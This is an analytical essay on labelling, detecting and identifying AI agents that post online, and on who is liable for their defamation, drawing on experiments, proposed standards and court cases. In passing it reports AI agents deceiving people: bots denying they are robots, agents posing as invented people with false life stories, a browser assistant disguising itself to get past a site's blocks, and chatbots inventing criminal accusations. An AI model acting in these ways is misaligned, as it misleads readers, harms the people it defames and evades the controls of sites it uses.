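Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of the policy and rated the policy again. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no information about the author.

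The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made little difference.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| AI label against human expert label | −1.0 | −2.9 to +0.8 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The intervals are consistent with a small effect, but an AI label probably reduced the message's influence by less than a fifth compared with no label. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. Older participants, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

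For agents that pose as people, the second comparison is probably more relevant. In the group without a label, 31% already thought that an AI had written the message, so many of them would have learned nothing new from a label. On a forum where readers assume that accounts belong to people, a label would correct more mistakes and might have a somewhat larger effect.

The label's wording matters too. "Expert AI model" may have given the message some authority as well as taking some away, while a plain "automated account" label might not add any. The messages also relied on evidence and logic, which readers can judge without knowing the author. A post that begins "I was evicted last winter" relies on its author having been evicted, so an AI label would ruin its effect. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to matter more for human-sounding appeals.

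Other experiments give mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier studies, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the label named an AI author rather than a human one. In another, readers who learned that advice came from an AI thought less of the source but were just as willing to use or share the advice. A third found hardly any penalty when the AI had tailored its messages to the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. People can say they find a labelled message unconvincing and still change their minds, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after.

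Labels may do more to reduce trust in news. Gallegos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Readers assumed that AI had written them entirely. This supports the tenant's complaint about having to label a post because an AI fixed her commas.

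So a legislature shouldn't adopt labels in the hope of protecting voters from persuasive agents. The experiments described earlier suggest that labels may even make people argue back less. A warning about a chatbot's persuasive intent seems to work better.

### The reader's choice about whom to talk to

A label can also let people decide whether to talk to an agent at all, and the same experiment is more encouraging on this point. Without a label, 39% of participants thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 95% knew an AI had written it, even though the label did not change their opinions of the policy.

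That is evidence that people believe a label, but not that they would act on it. The participants were taking a survey and had to read the message either way, so nobody could leave for a human conversation. The researchers also told them directly who the author was, whereas many people would miss a small badge on a crowded feed.

A label that barely reduces persuasion when nearly everyone has read it is unlikely to do more when few people notice it. Position is crucial, though, if the label is meant to inform people's choices, because it can't do that unless they notice it. Germany's requirement of a notice beside or before each post therefore makes more sense than requiring a badge on the profile.

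The purpose a state gives for requiring labels also affects its chances in court. If it says labels are meant to make agents less persuasive, the evidence suggests that the law won't work, and judges may ask why the government is trying to weaken lawful arguments. If it says people should know whether they are dealing with a person, it can show that labels achieve this, but it would still have to explain why knowing matters enough to justify a legal duty. That is easy for sales, fairly easy for elections, and harder for an argument about whether morning exercise is best, even if people would still feel cheated to learn that an AI had made it.

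### Operators who leave the label off

The most common practical objection is that honest operators will label their agents and dishonest ones won't. FIRE adds that this could help dishonest operators, because readers will assume that anything without a label came from a person. FIRE offers no measurements, but an invented example can make the reasoning precise.

Suppose agents run 200 of a forum's 1,000 accounts, and no account is labelled. A reader who picks an account at random has a 20% chance of meeting an agent. The forum then requires agents to be labelled, and the operators of 150 agents comply. Of the 850 accounts still without a label, 50 are agents, or about 6%. Readers now have reason to trust an unlabelled account more than before, and the operators who ignored the rule benefit from that trust.

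But the number of hidden agents has also fallen from 200 to 50, so readers will mistake an agent for a person far less often. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on which agents remain hidden. If the 150 now labelled were harmless and the 50 still hidden were all running scams, the forum has labelled the wrong accounts and made the scams a little more believable. If many of the 150 had been misleading people only because nobody had told their operators not to, the rule has achieved a good deal.

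Some operators also benefit more than others from the extra trust. Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that a reasoned case for a rent cap gains little from appearing to have a human author. A made-up story about being evicted, however, gains a great deal from it. Evading the label is therefore most dangerous when an agent lies about its own life, which a ban on false claims of personal experience already covers.

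Readers can't rely on asking an account whether it is an AI. Lamo and Calo cite reports from as early as 2013 of telemarketing bots that denied being robots, and they foresaw bots that would call in a person to help when challenged. A model provider can train its model to answer honestly, but an operator can choose another model or edit the answer before it appears. The Zurich researchers easily got models to write as an invented trauma counsellor.

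A duty to answer truthfully when asked "Are you an AI?", such as the one in California's failed AB 410, is still worth having. If an agent says nothing about what it is, people can dispute whether anyone meant to deceive. If it answers "No, I'm a nurse from Fresno", the person who asked can save the reply. An investigator would still have to show that software wrote it, but would not have to guess what readers had assumed.

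### What a duty to label is still good for

A labelling law works best on operators who have something to lose, such as retailers, political parties and tenants' associations. They can be identified and have lawyers, so they will usually comply once the rule is clear. The Knight essay expects California's 2018 law to influence businesses and political campaigns in this way, but to have little effect on foreign operators beyond its reach. Hosting companies are a particularly good target. If iLands added a label that users could not remove, that one decision would cover all the agents it hosts, including those whose operators have never heard of the law.

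Labels can also help with harms of scale, but only if someone acts on them. Lamo and Calo object that a thousand labelled bots can still make a politician look popular or get a topic trending, because people see the total rather than the individual accounts. That is true as long as the platform counts labelled agents like everyone else. A platform could exclude them from follower counts, votes and trends while still letting them post.

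If the platform goes much further, as X does with its limits on replies, it weakens the incentive to label. Instagram avoids this problem by not changing the reach of labelled posts. Platforms that want operators to declare their agents should keep the disadvantages of labelling small and heavily penalise concealment, punishing the operator as well as the account.

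## Proving who is human and who runs an agent

A platform can punish operators who conceal their agents only if it can find those agents. It can use detection, in which software guesses from an account's writing, timing or behaviour whether a person runs it. It can also require proof, in which people show that they are people, or agents show who is responsible for them. Proof burdens honest users more than detection does, so a platform needs a good reason to require it. The main reason is that even a good detector makes many mistakes when most accounts belong to people.

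### Why a good detector flags so many people

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and agents run 20,000 of them. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people.

| Who runs the account | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| People | 980,000 | 19,600 | 960,400 |

About half of the 38,600 flagged accounts are human. The detector is rarely wrong about any particular person, but there are 49 people for every agent, so it flags more people than agents. For 95% of the flagged accounts to be agents, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 1,000.

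A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If each detector wrongly flagged a random 2% of 980,000 people, both would flag only about 392 of them. But any detector based on writing style will probably flag a person whose formal English reads like a chatbot's.

Recent measurements suggest that a 95% catch rate is too optimistic. One detector in the 2026 study of browser agents missed 39.1% of them. If the platform's detector did the same and still flagged 2% of people, it would catch only 12,180 agents, and 62% of the flagged accounts would be human. Readers can't make up for the missed agents, since fewer than a third of those who saw an unlabelled message in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment recognised that an AI had written it.

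Detection is still useful for deciding whom to ask for proof, which is how X and Reddit use it. In the example, the platform could challenge only the 38,600 flagged accounts. If one in 20 of the people wrongly flagged could not or would not supply the proof, 980 people would lose their accounts instead of 19,600. Whether that is acceptable depends on what supplying the proof involves and whether an agent can obtain it too.

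### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real, distinct person, without revealing which person. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a defence against deception by AI. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on how to design such systems, describes three parties: the user, the issuer of the credential and the service that accepts it. One common design works like this:

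1. The issuer, which could be a government or a company, checks that the applicant is a person and doesn't already hold one of its credentials. It might inspect a passport or scan an iris.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it using a method that prevents the issuer from recognising it later.
3. When the person opens an account, the phone proves to the platform that it holds a secret signed by the issuer, without sending the secret.
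4. The phone also combines the secret with the platform's name to compute a second number, which the platform stores.

The stored number is *H*(*s*, *d*), where *s* is the secret, *d* is the platform's name and *H* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The number is always the same for one person on one platform, so if the tenant tries to open a second account on X, her phone produces the number X already has, and X can refuse. Her phone produces a different number for a Mastodon server, so the two platforms can't use these numbers to match her accounts, even if they share their records. The issuer can't tell where she has used the credential either. Cryptographers call this unlinkability, but it doesn't stop anyone from comparing her writing style or her network address.

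Like X's camera check, a credential does not prove that its holder writes the posts, since the campaigner could open an account with hers and let her agent run it. But credentials do limit the number of accounts, which a posting cap on each account can't do. An operator who wants 1,000 accounts needs credentials from 1,000 people. Credentials also make suspensions last, because a banned person can't come back with a new email address. That helps against trolls but is hard on someone suspended by mistake, so a platform that adopts credentials needs a better appeals process than most have now.

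The weakness is that people can lend or sell their credentials. Someone who never uses X loses little by letting a stranger use the one account they're allowed there. If 1,000 people each sold their credential for 20 dollars, an operator would pay 20,000 dollars for accounts that now cost almost nothing. That price would put most spammers out of business but hardly trouble a government running an influence campaign. An issuer can require the phone to check its owner's face each time, but the owner can unlock it for a friend or a paying customer. If credentials expired after a few months, the buyer would at least need the seller's help to renew them.

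Requiring people to prove they are human would also exclude some who have no passport or suitable phone, or who don't want a company to scan their eyes. A single issuer of credentials could exclude anyone it chose from every platform that relied on it. Having several issuers reduces that danger, but if five of them don't compare records, one person can hold five credentials. Most platforms could tolerate five accounts per person, since that is far fewer than 1,000.

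World ID, from Tools for Humanity, is the best-known product of this kind. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred the company from paying people for scans, because the payment could undermine their consent. Payment is also likely to attract the people most tempted to sell the credential afterwards.

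The checks that X and Reddit use on suspicious accounts are much weaker. A selfie or a wave at the camera shows that someone was there, but not that they have only one account. If each wave takes ten seconds, one person could verify 1,000 accounts in under three hours, unless the platform compared the faces. Tests of ability get less reliable as AI improves. *Personhood Credentials* mentions one example, Idena, a blockchain that uses a form of Turing test to establish that its members are human and distinct.

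### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier is a verifiable mark that shows which agent is acting and, directly or through a trusted holder, who operates it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also allows for a simpler version that shows only that some agent took part, much like an ordinary label. The fuller version can come with an "agent card" with more information about the agent.

Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. They think IDs are most justified when an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people. The iLands agents contacted real people when they emailed strangers to ask for work.

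Moderators need an ID that lasts longer than one session. If the campaigner's agent starts a new session every half hour, suspending a session's ID achieves little. An ID for the agent's files lasts longer, but she can copy the files. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that personhood credentials offer no model here because agents have no bodies to check and copying an agent costs almost nothing. It suggests that systems might instead rely on statements from operators or on deposits that operators would forfeit. With either method, a platform would be counting operators rather than agents.

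*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that IDs could help investigators after an incident and let a platform act against one harmful agent without shutting down others. It also notes that sites serving people as well as agents would find IDs harder to adopt, because they can't easily turn away visitors without one. Moltbook, which expects only agents, could require IDs, but on X an account without one might belong to a person. Thieves could also steal IDs, for example to get a rival's agent suspended.

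### Proof of what the operator authorised

If the campaigner gives her agent her password, the platform can't tell the two apart. Authenticated delegation is meant to replace password sharing. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind "Sign in with Google" buttons and the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. The extensions let a website verify that it is dealing with an agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

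On a forum that supported this, the campaigner would sign in with a company that vouches for her identity and get a digital token. A second token would describe her agent. A third would record what she allows it to do, such as post up to 20 replies a day until the vote on the rent cap. The agent would present all three, and the forum could reject a 21st reply in one day. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also favours tokens that name both the user and the agent over agents that impersonate their users.

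Such a record would have helped Wikipedia's editors, who had only TomWikiAssist's account of what its operator had authorised. But permissions of this kind work best for actions that software can count or block. A token that limits an agent to 20 replies can't stop the agent from defaming a landlord in one of them, and it doesn't show that the campaigner has read what the agent posted.

Payment companies are further along, because a shop needs to know that a customer agreed to pay. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), users of Google's Agent Payments Protocol sign a mandate tied to the exact contents of the purchase by a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters those contents. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents. If the tenants' association used something similar for posts, its secretary could sign the precise wording of each draft he approved. The signature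 would be useful evidence in a dispute about whether the words were his, but it wouldn't prove he had read them, because he could set his computer to sign 200 drafts a day automatically.

### Signed web requests, from key to check

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for agents that want websites to recognise them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Websites now rely mostly on two weaker signals, the user-agent string and the network address. The user-agent string is a line of text in which a browser or bot names itself, and any program can copy another's. Network addresses are a weak signal because cloud companies rent theirs to many customers.

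The draft replaces these signals with a signature:

1. The company behind the agent creates a matching pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own website.
2. Each time the agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to sign a few details, including the site it is contacting, the address of the public key and the time at which the signature expires.
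3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
4. If the check succeeds, the website applies whatever policy it has for that address. It can allow the agent, slow it down or block it.

Someone without the private key can't produce a new signature that passes the third step. A successful check therefore shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed those details. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can also drop one address and set up another, which Meunier and Major don't try to prevent because the protocol "targets honest clients". A fraudster can publish a key as easily as a bank can, so a signature doesn't show that a victim would have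 anyone to sue.

Stolen keys are also a problem because the draft provides no way to cancel one immediately. The company can delete the key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire.

For content moderation, the biggest gap is that the basic signature doesn't cover the text of a post. The same signature would be valid for any text the agent sent to that site before the signature expired. An agent can also sign a hash of the text, but the draft doesn't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages. A platform that wanted evidence of who had published an accusation would have to require the signed hash.

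The standard also suits companies better than individuals. If iLands signed for all its agents with one address, X could limit them as a group but couldn't tell one user's agent from another's. A campaigner who runs OpenClaw at home would have to publish keys herself. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a named person, because websites could use the key to track that person.

None of this helps find hidden agents. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major say that a site's operators can't learn anything about the sender from the lack of one.

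Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures and recommends that they expire after about a minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The working group had planned to submit finished specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but this one was still a draft in September.

The four kinds of proof answer different questions.

| Proof | What it can show | What it leaves open |
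|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A real person is behind the account and has only a limited number of accounts | Whether that person writes the posts |
| Agent identifier | Which agent is acting | Whether copies of it are acting under other identifiers |
| Authenticated delegation | Who authorised the agent, and for what | Whether they know what it has posted |
| Signed request | Which key signed the request | Who holds the key, and whether they are honest |

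The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on how such methods could fit together. In February 2026 it published a draft project plan, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project concerns agents that use organisations' own systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans to follow it with a practical demonstration. A solution for employers may not work for social networks. An employer knows who its staff are and can require them to register their agents, while a social network often knows little more about its users than an email address.

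### Amazon v. Perplexity

All these identifiers are voluntary. The main legal dispute over whether an agent that acts for a user should have to identify itself concerns shopping. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can buy things for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon says Comet passes itself off as Google's Chrome browser, so that the assistant looks like an ordinary customer.

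Before Comet came out, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon (2025) demanded in an October letter that Perplexity identify Comet's agents openly and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity had chosen not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed the assistant and let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused the order and then overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could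 make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

Judge Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the facts before the court, so it doesn't give agents a right to hide. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

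Amazon has since changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September it filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) says that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

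Amazon's case for identification comes down to three steps.

1. A website may decide who can use it and on what conditions.
2. It can't apply its conditions to agents unless it knows which visitors are agents.
3. So agents should identify themselves. *Objection: the visitor is the user, and people don't owe a website a list of the software that helps them.*

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which take orders openly and leave a restaurant free to refuse. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* defends the objection to making agents identify themselves. Browsers have long imitated one another because websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's user-agent string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi, another browser, mostly sends Chrome's string. The essay argues that if a site's terms can ban undeclared agents, they can also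 ban ad blockers. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object to undeclared agents, since an agent can ignore the products that sellers pay Amazon to promote.

Civil liberties groups sided with Perplexity on the hacking law. The American Civil Liberties Union joined a brief opposing Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

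The objection is convincing for reading and shopping but less so for posting. When Comet buys soap, no other customer has to deal with it. When the campaigner's agent replies to a stranger, the stranger, who never chose to use the software, spends time answering and may come away thinking that one more voter supports the cap. Rules could therefore let people browse with an undeclared agent but require them to declare one that talks to other people.

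Amazon's demand also discourages disclosure, much as X's limits on labelled accounts do, because Amazon wanted identification partly so that it could refuse entry.

### People who rely on automation

Some people need software to do what others do with a mouse and keyboard. Suppose the tenant can't use her hands. She dictates a post, and an agent opens the forum, fills in the form and publishes her exact words. Her account isn't an agent account, because she chooses what it posts. But a detector may pick up the software operating her browser, and she could be suspended under X's ban on such software. If her agent signed its requests, the signature would mark her visits as automated.

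Exempting people who choose their own words would protect someone who uses software to dictate posts, but platforms can't observe who chose the words. The fairest approach is probably to believe people who say they dictate unless their account does something dictation wouldn't explain, such as holding 40 conversations at once.

Proofs of personhood can exclude disabled people. Some people cannot wave at a camera or hold their face in the frame, and some eye conditions may make an iris scan impossible. An issuer can offer an alternative, such as an in-person appointment, but each alternative gives dishonest applicants another way to cheat.

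### Agents that run on downloaded models

To avoid burdening users, a legislature might require model providers to identify every agent that runs on their models. That could work for models that people reach through a company's servers, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The provider doesn't see what such a copy does and can't switch it off. Amazon's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that Comet's assistant would stop if someone cut its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that this is a business choice, because Perplexity could supply a less powerful model that runs on the user's machine.

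Platforms could try to close this gap with attestation, in which a device confirms to a website what software it is running. A site could then admit only approved browsers. Educated Guesswork opposes this because it would let websites stop people from using the software they choose. The blocked software would probably include some tools that disabled people rely on. Attestation also wouldn't stop a determined operator, who could point a camera at an approved phone and have a machine tap the screen.

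Personhood credentials avoid the problem because they don't depend on the model. An operator with a private copy of an open-weight model still needs a person's credential for each account. But credentials only help if the platform asks all its users for them, or at least those whose accounts look suspicious.

### Counting operators without naming them

Moderators often need to know only which accounts share an operator, for example to apply a posting limit to each operator or to combine appeals from many agents. Personhood credentials could provide this information. The campaigner would use hers to register each of her agents, and all of them would carry the same number *H*(*s*, *d*) on that platform. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspended agents with 20 operators, the moderators would see 20 numbers and could review one appeal for each, without learning who the operators were.

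This approach would need rules for organisations, since several employees of one company could each register agents for it. It also would not help someone who wants to take the operator to court, because somebody has to know the operator's name for that.

### Public identity or identity in escrow

One option is to publish the operator's name. Another is escrow, in which a third party holds the name and releases it only if a court orders it to. An escrow system for agents could work as follows:

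1. The operator shows identity documents to an independent registrar.
2. The registrar issues an identifier for the agent.
3. The platform checks the identifier and learns that a verified operator stands behind it, but not who.
4. If a court orders disclosure, the registrar reveals the name to the person who asked for it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes something similar for agents that do business. Each would act through a special kind of company, and others could check its credentials against a registry and trace who owns it, much as a bank looks up a company in a state register before lending it money. Unlike an ordinary company register, an escrow would keep the names confidential.

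| | Public identity | Identity in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Can see who is behind the agent and judge their motives | Learn only that someone is accountable |
| An operator who fears retaliation | Has no protection | Keeps their name private unless a court orders its release |
| A person the agent harms | Can contact the operator at once | Has to persuade a court first |
| Main dangers | Harassment, and false names that nobody has checked | Data breaches, dishonest registrars and pressure from governments |

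Requiring public identification makes sense for businesses and political parties, which have little claim to anonymity when they advertise. It is too much to require of a volunteer who campaigns for a rent cap and fears her landlord, and in the United States it would face a challenge under the constitutional protection of anonymous leaflets. Escrow gives her nearly as much privacy as she has now, and it gives a landlord whom an agent accuses of fraud a possible way to find the agent's operator.

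Going to court is too slow and expensive for smaller complaints. Most people who received unwanted emails from iLands agents wouldn't hire a lawyer to find out who ran the agents. A registrar could handle many such complaints by forwarding them to the operator without revealing the operator's name.

The greatest danger is the list of names, because a leak could expose thousands of people who had been promised privacy. To reduce that risk, one organisation could hold the encrypted names and another the key, so that a thief would have to break into both. Protecting operators from governments is harder. A registrar in a country that jails critics would have to hand over their names, so operators there would need to use a registrar abroad. But if operators can choose any country, a fraudster can pick one whose registrars ignore foreign courts, so platforms would have to decide which registrars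 to trust.

It would also have to decide who needs to register. If every user had to, 980,000 people in the opening example would hand over their documents so that the platform could identify the operators of 20,000 agents. If only operators of declared agents had to, they would have another reason not to declare them. The best compromise is probably to require registration above a certain scale, for instance from anyone who runs more than five accounts or posts more than 200 times a day. Few people would exceed those limits, but an operator who wanted to flood the platform would have to exceed them. An agent that makes one false accusation against a landlord, however, would stay well below them.

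## Liability when the operator is known

An injured person may learn the operator's name from a registrar or a court, but that doesn't determine who pays. Suppose the campaigner runs her agent openly under her own name. She tells it to win support for the rent cap and to stay polite and accurate, then never looks at what it posts. In its second week, the agent falsely writes that a local landlord has a conviction for fraud, and two tenants who read the post cancel their leases. The landlord knows whom to sue, but whether he would win depends mainly on defamation law. The main AI cases in that area so far concern companies whose chatbots made something up, not people who set an agent running.

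### The elements of defamation

According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a defamation claimant in the United States must prove that the defendant made a false factual claim that harms the claimant's reputation, published it and was at fault, and that the claimant suffered damage. Lyons (2026) explains in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that even if a court treats AI output as protected speech, the protection doesn't extend to defamation.

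Three of the elements are fairly easy to establish here. "He has a conviction for fraud" is a statement of fact that anyone can check, unlike "he is greedy". The cancelled leases are damage. Publication only means that the statement reached someone other than the landlord. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes the usual American definition, which covers communication "intentionally or by a negligent act". The campaigner meant her agent to post, though not this statement, so she would have trouble denying publication.

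Fault is the difficult element to prove. A private person such as the landlord usually has to prove at least negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A reporter who invents a conviction knows it is false, but the campaigner didn't know the sentence existed, and a model has no state of mind that the law recognises. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that in a suit against Google, the malice would have to be Google's, not the AI's.

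If nobody chose the words, a court has to look for fault in what people did before or after the post appeared. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) focuses on what they did before. It compares selecting a chatbot's training data, setting its limits and building its safeguards to a news organisation hiring reporters and writing their guidelines. An operator makes smaller decisions of the same kind about which model to use, what instructions to write, and whether to read any of the output.

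### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, who edits a gun news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the group was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling its money. When Riehl asked for the text of the complaint, ChatGPT fabricated one with the wrong case number. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

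Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out the court's reasons, any of which would have been serious trouble for Walters:

- A reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew within 90 minutes that this was one.
- Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's place would have done differently.
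- He was a public figure, and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors ruled out actual malice.
- He admitted that he had suffered no damage.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been, which "is not a negligence standard".

That last point also helps operators, so the campaigner isn't negligent merely because she knew that agents sometimes get things wrong. The rest of the ruling helps her much less. The warnings protected OpenAI because Riehl, the only reader, had seen them, but people who read the campaigner's agent's post on a forum have seen no such warning. The campaigner has, because OpenAI's terms told users to evaluate the accuracy of output, including by human review. That warning is evidence against an operator who publishes without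 checking. Writing from the defence side, Fuller (2026) similarly concludes in *Defamation by AI* that people who repeat chatbots' inventions may face a wave of claims even if AI companies keep winning.

Labelling the account as an AI probably wouldn't protect the operator from liability. Browning notes that newspapers still lose libel suits even though everyone knows they make mistakes.

### Wolf River, Starbuck and the Munich publishers

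Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has a much stronger case than Walters had. It says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google showed, even after the chief executive said it was false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. It also appears not to be a public figure, so negligence would be enough to establish fault. But the January 2026 ruling sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, and did not decide whether Google was at fault.

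The landlord's case is closer to Wolf River than to Walters because he is a private person, his tenants believed the post, and he can quantify his losses.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further in his lawsuit against Google. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him, and Google's legal department received written complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, the first made on 14 August, including claims that he had been accused of rape and had a criminal record.

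At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the claimant's allegations and asks whether the claim could succeed, not whether it is likely to, so the ruling does not find that Google defamed Starbuck. Adams provisionally accepted his allegation that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, though such an admission is not reliable evidence. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, and she declined to consider Google's disclaimers because nobody had yet shown their wording or who saw them.

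Under Adams's opinion, actual malice has to be "brought home" to the people in an organisation who are responsible for the publication. That could be difficult at Google, where she did not rule out that they included the legal department. It is simpler for a volunteer with one agent, because only one person's state of mind is at issue.

The other part concerns complaints. If the right people at Google learned of particular falsehoods, could have stopped them and did nothing, that would be evidence of actual malice. Suppose the landlord emails the campaigner on Tuesday with proof that he has no conviction. If the post is still up on Friday, she can no longer say that nobody chose those words, because she decided to leave them up. Her best excuse would be that she never saw the email, perhaps because the agent reads her inbox. A court might well consider it careless to leave her inbox to the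 agent.

A German court has been tougher on Google. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that on 28 May 2026 a regional court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. An AI Overview had linked them to subscription traps and fraud by confusing them with shady firms. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the court answered that the summary was "a self-contained statement" and Google's own. Google said it would appeal.

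The remedy explains part of the difference. German law lets a claimant obtain an order to stop without proving that the defendant was careless; fault matters when he asks for money. Such an order would get the post removed, which is what the landlord most urgently needs, and the court would not have to decide what the campaigner should have foreseen.

There is still little case law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (June 2026) counted the eighth and ninth AI libel suits in US courts. Several earlier ones ended without a ruling on AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta. In another case, a judge sent an aerospace expert's claim against Microsoft to private arbitration because the expert had accepted Microsoft's terms of service. An operator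 will rarely be able to force arbitration this way, since the people her agent writes about usually haven't agreed to any terms with her.

### Negligence, employers and strict liability

A court or legislature could hold the campaigner responsible on three different grounds.

| Ground | What the landlord has to show | If she never looked |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | She set up or supervised the agent without reasonable care, and this led to the harm | Probably liable, if reasonable checks would have prevented it |
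| Responsibility as for an employee | The agent was doing the job she gave it, and a person who wrote the same post would have been liable | Liable |
| Strict liability | Her agent posted the accusation and it harmed him | Liable, as she would be if she had checked |

Under negligence, the operator's harmless instructions help her defence, but her failure to check the agent's posts weakens it. How much care is reasonable should depend on the risk. An agent that posts rainfall figures needs little supervision, while one that argues about local housing needs more because it will sooner or later mention a real person. Precautions can take little time. If the agent writes 300 posts a week and six of them name a private individual, she could have it hold back those six until she has read them, which would take ten minutes.

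The landlord would still have to prove that the missing precaution mattered. If his tenants cancelled within an hour of the post, a weekly review would have come too late, and only a rule that held the post back would have helped. He would also have to show what a reasonable person in the defendant's position does, which Walters failed to do in his negligence claim. Unlike newspapers and their editors, volunteers who run agents have hardly any established practices. Platform rules could supply a standard. If a forum required operators to approve any post that names a private person before it goes up, a court could hold an operator to that rule.

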